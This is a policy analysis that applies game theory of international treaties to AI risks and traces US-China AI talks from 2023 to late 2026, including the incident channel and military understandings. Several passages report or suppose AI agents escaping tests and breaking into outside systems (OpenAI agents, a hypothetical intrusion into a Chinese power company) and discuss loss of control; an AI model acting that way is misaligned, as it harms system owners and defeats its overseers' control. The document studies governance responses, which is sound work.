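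In a best-shot problem, the largest single contribution determines the result, so one country can be enough. A team that finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software protects everybody who installs the fix, and a second team that finds the same flaw adds nothing. But every country may wait for another to act, which is why Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free riding to be worst here. A country with a big enough stake will act without waiting, like the one that builds Olson's center alone.

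### Why a group holds together, and why it stays small

No world government can make a country join a treaty or keep to it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member is better off staying in, given what the others would do if it left. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyzes this in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all contributed.

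Suppose a country gives up c = 10 to contribute, and each contribution gives every country b. If k countries contribute, each of them gains kb − 10 and each other country gains kb. The contributors have a net gain only if kb is more than 10. The table shows the results for b = 6 and b = 3.

| Contributors (k) | Each contributor, b = 6 | Each outsider, b = 6 | Each contributor, b = 3 | Each outsider, b = 3 |
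|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 6 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 15 |

Contributors profit if there are at least two of them at b = 6, or at least four at b = 3. Schelling defined this smallest profitable group and noted that its members gain but resent the free riders, who gain more. At b = 6, the two contributors get 2 each, and everyone else gets 12 without contributing.

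The pair can still cooperate. If one country stops contributing, the other would lose 4 by continuing alone, so it stops too, and the first country's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Both can foresee this, so neither leaves. The same is true of the group of four at b = 3, because if one country left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing.

If a third country joins the pair at b = 6, each of the three gets 8. If one then leaves, the other two continue, because they still get 2 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. The country that left gets 12 instead of 8. All three members have this incentive to leave, so the group is likely to shrink back to two.

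The other members could threaten to stop contributing if anyone leaves, but in a large group the threat is hard to believe. If ten countries contribute at b = 3, each gets 20. When one leaves, the remaining nine still get 17 each, and they would lose all of it by carrying out the threat, so they would be tempted to forgive and renegotiate. In the usual theory of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size. Barrett objects that the players must also be willing, as a group, to carry out the punishment once someone stops cooperating.

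Agreements therefore tend to be weakest where they would do the most good. In a world of ten countries, full cooperation at b = 6 would be worth 500 in total, and the self-enforcing pair delivers a fifth of that, 100. At b = 3, full cooperation would be worth 200, and the group of four delivers two-fifths, 80. A very large group can hold together only if it has little to gain. At b = 0.06, the smallest profitable group has 167 members, and each would give up 10 to end up 0.02 better off.

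Barrett therefore finds no fixed number of countries that is too many, since three are too many for some problems and 200 are few enough for others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had reached a similarly pessimistic result, that treaties among many countries do little better than no treaty. Contributions in these models need not be all or nothing. In the version in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, the coalition does more as it grows and cuts back when a member leaves, so a country loses something by leaving even if the agreement survives. That could suit a joint effort to watch for engineered pathogens, since members can expand or shrink the effort.

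Members can also change these incentives. At b = 6, a country gains 4 by leaving a group that will carry on without it, because it saves 10 but loses the 6 it got from its own contribution. A penalty on outsiders worth more than 4 would keep it in, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer were meant to do. For AI, the penalty might be losing access to advanced chips or to the members' best models. But members may be unwilling to impose it if their own companies would lose sales. Oye adds that an embargo can fail if a single supplier keeps selling.

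Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheating country can do is behave like an outsider. This depends on the others noticing. When a country leaves openly, its partners can respond, but a country that secretly trains a forbidden model keeps the benefit of their restraint. Cheating may therefore be the harder problem for AI. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) says that a treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and demand enough to matter, all at the same time. A treaty that asks for almost nothing can easily meet the first two conditions.

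### Why each extra country makes a deal harder

Barrett's model leaves out the difficulty of negotiating, which Oye illustrates by comparing two crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had to work out each other's interests and find terms, which was harrowing but possible. This was far harder in 1914, when there were several powers and alliances to understand at once. With more countries, it is also more likely that one of them is reckless, cares little about the future, or has a government too weak to keep its word.

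Punishing a defector also gets harder as more countries join. If there are only two, either can answer a broken promise by withdrawing a favor, which hurts only the other side. In a group of twenty, withdrawing a shared benefit also hurts the nineteen that did nothing wrong, and some of them may then defect. One remedy is to agree on a list of what counts as a breach. Japan and the NATO countries kept such a list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so they didn't have to argue over other goods.

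Governments can avoid these difficulties by starting with fewer countries, but Oye points out that smaller groups usually produce smaller gains and can harm outsiders, who may then try to undermine the deal or ask to join it. How outsiders would respond to an AI agreement between two powers is hard to predict, and probably depends on whether they see it as a safety measure or a cartel.

### Matching the risks to the numbers

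The table gives my best classification of the main cross-border risks. None of the theorists had AI in mind, and several entries are debatable.

| Risk | How countries' efforts combine | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Weakest link for keeping attack tools from criminals; best shot for finding and fixing flaws | Every country with a capable model; for a fix, one country |
| Biological misuse | Weakest link | Every country with a capable model or a supplier of the key materials |
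| Military misreading | Separately for each pair of rivals | Two at a time |
| Loss of control | Weakest link if one system could endanger everyone; otherwise a sum | Every country with a frontier developer |
| Fraud | Sum | The few countries where most gangs operate, and those whose services they use |

Cyber misuse is the hardest case to classify. A skilled group needs only one unguarded model, but most criminals are not very persistent, and better safeguards on popular models would probably stop some of them. Protection against this everyday crime therefore depends more on countries' combined efforts than on the country with the weakest safeguards. It also depends on how quickly people install fixes. One country can write a patch, but a hospital stays exposed until it installs it.

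Biological misuse is only partly a weakest-link problem. An attacker needs advice, materials and laboratory skill, and the laxest country determines how hard each of these is to get. But one strong barrier can be enough to stop the attack. If one country's AI model gives dangerous advice freely, strict checks by every seller of synthetic DNA could still block the attacker. Getting all the sellers to take part may be easier than controlling AI models, because there are few sellers compared with the number of people who can download a model.

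The clearest case for an agreement between only two countries is the risk that one's military will misread the other's actions. A third country would add little to a direct line between Washington and Beijing. But the nine countries with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, although most of those pairs have no quarrel. And an agreement between two countries may not be enough if a third party fakes an attack by one on the other, or if an ally's warning system raises the alarm.

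The dispute over loss of control is about how bad it could get. On one view, the harm adds up across developers, as it did in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into some systems, and more care at OpenAI alone would have prevented those break-ins. People who fear an AI system that no one can shut down think that one such system, anywhere, might endanger everybody. On that view, the United States and China would gain little from an agreement to be careful if a third country built such a system. For now few countries could, so the two views recommend much the same list of participants, but the lists will diverge as more countries catch up.

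Each scam compound that closes means fewer fraud victims, so each country's efforts seem to add to the total reduction. But gangs do move, and the reduction is small if every closure only sends the workers across the nearest border. That gives countries with no scam centers today a reason to join an agreement before they get one.

### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that a government cares how much it gains, not whether its rival gains more. If an agreement were worth 2 to one power and 6 to the other, both would sign in Barrett's model. But a government that expects to fight or out-compete its partner may refuse because it would fall 4 behind. This problem is probably worst in agreements between two rivals, where each has only one other country to compare itself with, which is a reason to doubt the usual presumption that two is the easiest number. Oye also warns against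 assuming that a shared interest exists at all. If either side would rather race than have mutual restraint, he calls the situation Deadlock, and no treaty design will help.

The models also treat each country as one decision-maker. In AI, the country gets most of the benefit of safety, while a private firm bears much of the burden through slower releases and lost customers. A government may want an agreement that its leading developer lobbies against, and a firm may publish a model's weights before officials reach one. Success may therefore depend on how many firms take part rather than how many states, and a handful of companies in two countries could be a smaller group than a treaty's members.

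Governments do not know b, either. Some experts think that AI could help a novice make a weapon, and others think this is far-fetched. With c = 10, two governments that believe b is 6 will expect to gain by cooperating as a pair, while a government that believes b is 3 will want four members before it joins. If the pair goes ahead and b turns out to be 3, each of the two ends up 4 worse off than if they had done nothing. The government that believes b is 3 may sincerely think it prudent to wait for a larger group, but to the other two this will look like free riding.

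## What have the United States and China agreed?

In Barrett's models, the members of a small group start contributing to safety as soon as they form it. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for such a group on AI, and so far they have mostly agreed to talk. By the end of November 2026, they had an official AI dialogue, a plan for a direct line to report AI incidents, and a shared statement that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An American official has also described a broader understanding about military AI. The two governments have no treaty on any of this. They usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, and those accounts often differ.

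### Woodside to Busan, 2023 to 2025

The talks began with a meeting between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". China's foreign ministry also listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither side specified which risks it meant.

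American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI risks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in aisafetychina, a newsletter that follows the Chinese debate about AI.

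Neither government has fully explained why the talks stalled. The most likely reason is that each came to Geneva to complain about the other's conduct, and the United States did not intend to negotiate over its chip controls, China's main grievance. The American election then replaced Biden's administration with one that had not made the Woodside promise.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published these points in nearly the same words, which makes this their best documented understanding on AI. aisafetychina treats it as a product of the Geneva talks, but the public evidence for that is little more than that the talks came first.

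The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning systems and analysis that a leader relies on when deciding. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system would still comply with it, because a human would be making the decision. Sun Chenghao, an expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines.

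On October 30, 2025, Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, for the first time since returning to office. The meeting was about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. In the Chinese account, Xi also named AI as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation, alongside work against telecom fraud and infectious disease. AI talks did not follow until 2026.

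### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, ranked upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said their aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

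China may have wanted a wider agenda from the start. Before the summit Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which would apply to a developer's own models as much as to a terrorist's use of them. From the first week, the two governments evidently described the same agreement differently, but that does not show whether the agenda has since widened.

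Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. On September 20 he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the discussion did not include controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

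The first Chinese accounts did not mention the proposal. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and had included AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman said that He and Bessent, who led the two sides, had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

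The United States and China had already held talks in Geneva in 2024, before the first meeting under the new dialogue mechanism. Diplomats and White House security staff ran the 2024 talks, while trade negotiators were in charge in 2026. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department, the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

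This arrangement adds AI to a series of trade talks that had already run for eight rounds and that both presidents want to continue. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now stop the AI talks too. Trade negotiators also know little about testing models, although either side could bring experts.

### Washington: two texts, two names

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published on the 25th by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the 26th, both governments had published lists of outcomes that included AI. It was seventh of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)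 quotes what the White House fact sheet said about AI.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
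| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

The two texts are otherwise so similar that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House wrote that the presidents had agreed on the term, but Chinese officials and state media still use "AI". Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use the term they preferred.

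The mismatch in terms is probably harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot helping a gang break into a bank is not an "SI incident". A shared definition would settle the question, but neither text contains one.

Under the American wording, "by" November, a meeting in October would have met the deadline. The Korea Times took that phrase to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese wording, "in" November, required an exchange that month.

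The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Chinese text does not link it to AI, though it could be useful if an automated system caused a scare. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who think the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

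### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10 that the two countries had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious AI incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the speech.

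Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Engineers there would see an intrusion coming from American servers, and the Chinese government might well assume that an American spy agency was behind it. A quick message from the US government explaining the accident and confirming that the company had shut the agent down could stop China from retaliating. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Australia, an American ally with little reason to suspect an attack.

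Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November and that contact still relied largely on senior officials talking directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That may be enough when Bessent and He are both available and on good terms, but it is poorly suited to an incident that starts in the middle of the night or after one of them has left office.

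According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

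The New York proposal set its threshold at incidents that amount to national security events, a term each government could interpret as it liked. Australia's leaders reacted differently from one another to the Medicare breach, and two rival governments would probably differ more.

Bessent spoke of one government notifying the other about a serious incident involving its own models. That suits a runaway agent on a company's servers but fits open-weight models badly. If a gang in Ohio altered a Chinese model and used it to attack hospitals, the Chinese government would not know there was anything to report.

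A government can pass on only what it knows, and companies can be slow to inform governments, as OpenAI was with Australia. Neither Washington text mentions a duty for companies to report to their own government. Without one, warnings could arrive months late even if the channel worked perfectly.

Neither text requires a government that receives an alert to answer it, or even to confirm that it arrived. This is a concern with China. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs, even though a phone line existed.

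Some people on the Chinese side apparently want firmer terms. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on someone close to the Chinese negotiators. It suggests that the November round should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. This is not an official position, and penalties are easier to propose than to negotiate, but these terms go further than anything Bessent has described in public.

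### Shenzhen: a military understanding with no text

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026, in Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party controls). The American account had not appeared by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

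Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which the Chinese account did not mention. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

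These are different rules. If a general orders an attack on an island and sends in drones that choose their own targets, the general has kept the third version, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the first, because the drones are making military decisions without a human. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is over cases like this one. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike.

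VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military understanding. Xi's promise was made public only through an American business channel. The Chinese sentence about human control could cover it, but could equally refer to chatbots or power stations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The 2024 Lima statement covered far less, but both governments put it in writing.

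The two militaries were meeting in Shanghai that week, from November 18 to 20, and could have discussed AI. The Chinese defense ministry's summary, in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), covers safety at sea and in the air and does not mention AI.

### The November round and the Miami summit

There is little evidence on whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the respected Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month, without giving a day.

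Whether the two delegations met on November 27 remains unconfirmed. In a speech on December 3, Qiu Wenxing, the minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, reviewed the year's achievements, including three meetings between the presidents, and named AI safety as a field where the countries should coordinate more. 聯合新聞網's report on the speech, *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸*, does not mention a November round. This may mean that the delegations did not meet or that little came of it, but the evidence is weak because a short news report leaves out most of a speech.

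The Americans could also say that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange, which would mean both governments met the deadline. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But that is a job for engineers and would be hard to do at a meeting between presidents, and nothing published from Shenzhen shows that it happened.

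Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). AI has not been confirmed as a topic for either the summit or their meeting. The subjects that officials and reporters have linked to Miami are tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. They could easily discuss AI anyway, as they have at each of their meetings this year.

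### The unofficial talks behind the official ones

Experts had discussed much of this for years before the governments did. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on the subject is between Brookings and Tsinghua. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They focused on military AI, including which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how to keep AI away from nuclear command. The two institutions later published a joint glossary of AI terms, which looks more useful now that the governments can't agree on a name for the technology.

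Other unofficial talks have dealt with AI companies' own models. In 2023 the Shaikh Group, a mediation organization, brought staff from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with Chinese experts in Geneva. Leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval.

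It is hard to show that any of this caused the official agreements. The best evidence comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings. On May 12, 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, she called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed a few narrow steps instead: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Within six months the governments had agreed to the communication channel, and Bessent was expecting the technical exchanges.

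Bessent proposed the incident alerts in New York, and he probably didn't need Tsinghua to suggest the idea, since Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The more plausible benefit of Track 2 is that some of Beijing's advisers had already been arguing for the alerts when he proposed them. Experts are still working on the details. In October, Brookings hosted a discussion on practical steps for the new dialogue, which the state-run China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

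### From talk to binding rule

On the ladder from talks through voluntary commitments to binding rules, the outcomes so far are all on the lower two rungs.

| Outcome | Who put it in writing | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Each government separately | Talk |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both, in nearly the same words | Voluntary commitment |
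| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both, under different names | Talk |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Voluntary commitment, not yet carried out by mid-November |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September 2026 | Both announced the plan | None until they conclude it; then probably a voluntary commitment |
| AI "always remains under human control", November 2026 | China | Talk: Xi said what the countries should do |
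| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Neither; Bessent described it on television | At most a voluntary commitment |

The nuclear statement barely reaches the second rung, because the presidents affirmed a need but did not promise to act on it. Either government could break the Shenzhen understanding with little damage to its reputation, because nobody outside the talks knows exactly what was agreed.

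A binding rule looks unlikely while Trump is in office. On the day he met Xi, he told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his remarks alongside Xi's. Trump was objecting to worldwide rules and might not object as much to a two-country deal, but a treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

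A voluntary agreement can still be useful if the two sides review it. In 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The rules are not a treaty, and pilots have broken them, but officers from both sides met in Shanghai in November to review the year's record again. Neither government has announced a similar review for anything they have agreed on AI.

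## Can talks about non-state actors widen to harder subjects?

In May 2026 Scott Bessent said the new AI talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November he was describing an agreement about how the two countries' armed forces should use AI. The talks seem to have widened fast, but talks can widen in four ways, and progress in one does not mean progress in the others.

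Talks can widen in four ways. The two sides can discuss new subjects, such as runaway AI agents as well as terrorists. They can bring in other countries, companies or scientists. They can move from talking to making promises, or from promises to legal duties. One side can also let the other see evidence that it is keeping its word. Two presidents can easily add subjects to an agenda in an afternoon, but either would find it very hard to let a rival's inspectors into a data center.

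### Why non-state actors are the easiest start

A gang that uses AI to shut down hospitals could target either the United States or China, and neither government has to restrain its own army, spies or companies to fight it. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, thinks this makes non-state actors an easier subject than military or economic affairs, because the two countries can keep the most dangerous AI abilities from third parties without constraining each other's AI development. The subject also mostly avoids quarrels over which country gains more. If American police catch someone making a toxin with a chatbot's help, the balance of power between the two countries stays the same.

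This argument works better for models behind a login than for models that anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Chinese developers release almost all their models as open weights because they want their technology embedded in other countries' systems. Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists is the easiest subject for talks, but it could eventually mean keeping some of those weights private, which Chinese companies would see as a limit on their business. The Trump administration wouldn't like it much either, since its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models.

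Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow whose essay opens the collection, makes three proposals. The first is a common set of safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on the help they give with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If American and Chinese models refused the same requests, attackers could no longer get around one country's refusals by using the other's models, though they could still turn to models from elsewhere.

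Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI: what they did, sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behavior, and possibly who they were. Suppose an American company bans a user for asking how to disable a water plant, and the same person tries a Chinese model a week later. Neither company alone would see the pattern. But the governments disagree about who is dangerous. For years China had an Interpol notice out for Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur leader it calls a terrorist, until Interpol deleted the notice in 2018. American officials would be right to hesitate before giving China names. Sharing methods without names would be safer and probably still useful.

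Chan's last proposal is for formal and informal emergency lines, which officials would also use in quiet times to discuss new risks. The AI incident channel comes close to this and is the only one of his proposals that the two governments have announced. Chan's example was a disguised attack by a third party, while Bessent has mostly talked about incidents involving a country's own models.

Qi Haotian agrees with Chan and adds three conditions for cooperation to be feasible. It should be problem-oriented, with officials working on a specific danger, such as AI-assisted intrusions into hospital networks, without first settling their political differences. It should be incremental, starting with steps such as parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, limited exchanges between regulators, and Track 2 exercises. It should also be compatible with development, so that efforts to prevent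 misuse don't hold back legitimate uses or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Qi's list is a better guide to starting the talks than to widening them, because the last condition, strictly applied, would probably rule out any agreement to slow AI down.

Michael O'Hanlon, the American who replies to Chan, is less hopeful. He expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories don't have large sites that outsiders can easily recognize. He sees promise in screening the people who seek advanced tools for making DNA, but he thinks such measures will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose and don't use these technologies against each other. He also suggests that China and Taiwan need to find a formula for living together. If he is right, small acts of cooperation will not repair relations between the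 major powers, because those relations have to improve before the cooperation can work.

### Would one subject lead to the next?

Supporters of starting small hope that cooperation will grow by itself. Officials who work together on terrorism get to know each other. They agree on definitions and on how to test models, and can reuse that work on other subjects. They also have to discuss incidents that turn out not to fit the original category. An intruder in a Chinese power company's network, for example, could be a gang, an American company's escaped AI agent or an American spy agency, and finding out which requires considering all three.

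Crises have often interrupted contacts between the United States and China. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beijing also pulled back after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese jet collided in 2001. The people in those talks may well have trusted each other, but they didn't decide whether the talks continued.

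Fentanyl is the counter-example, since cooperation on it has lasted through a trade war. After the September summit, the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more precursor chemicals, and both governments said that police had recently made arrests, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But China's help was part of a bargain made at Busan in 2025, in which the United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. This is decent evidence that two rivals can keep a narrow arrangement going when both get something in return, but it is little evidence of whether they trust each other.

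Another problem is that American and Chinese engineers could spend a year building an excellent working relationship without either being able to commit a government to anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test AI models have no power to make decisions and those with power lack the expertise. It lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China.

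Shared definitions look like a stronger step, at least for technical matters. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus works the same way whether that person is a terrorist or a soldier. The United States and China may already be close on such tests. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

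Definitions that depend on motives don't carry over as well. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Political terms can also be ambiguous. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he might mean that AI should be safe for its users, or that China should not depend on foreign technology.

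Much of what the theory predicts has already happened for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 21, the day after the new dialogue's first meeting, Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols on uncontrollable agents and on non-state actors' use of cyber and biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

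Incidents are much less likely to lead to talks about states' own use of AI. A government has good reason to report that a company's agent has escaped, because the report clears its own spies of blame, but it has no reason to report what those spies did. If the intruder in the Chinese power company really was American intelligence, Washington would deny it or say nothing. Beijing knows this, so it would have to treat even an honest denial with some suspicion, and each covert operation later exposed would make the channel less useful for accidents.

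### How far should the talks go?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a modest technical exchange, without negotiation. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's. The agenda would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that China would see pressure over open models as a backdoor way to hold it back, and that giving China access to the strongest American models is politically impossible in Washington. They would consider red lines only after a long period of confidence-building.

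They are arguing partly with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to produce agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of those weapons, so neither was doing the other a favor, and they negotiated only when and how to say so.

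Although they want narrow talks, their list of subjects goes beyond non-state actors. It includes AI failures that could damage critical infrastructure, methods of alignment (getting models to do what their users intend) and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. In effect, they would let the agenda grow without either side taking on any obligations. But without any commitment, each side will share only what it doesn't mind the other having, which may not be the most useful material.

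The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the talks to cover much more. Before the September meeting, its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the American side to raise loss of control directly and to ask whether China would consider ways to moderate the speed of AI development. The idea of "pacing" came from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter did not define how pacing would work.

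The think tank mainly argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other, because self-interest is enough. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. Party leaders probably worry more about a rushed American model than about their own companies, so they should want to know what the United States is doing to prevent an accident. This is plausible, but it is an American guess at Chinese thinking. Xi has since called for AI to stay under human control, but has not publicly offered to slow anything down.

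It proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing development
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control
- a joint statement by the presidents about loss of control

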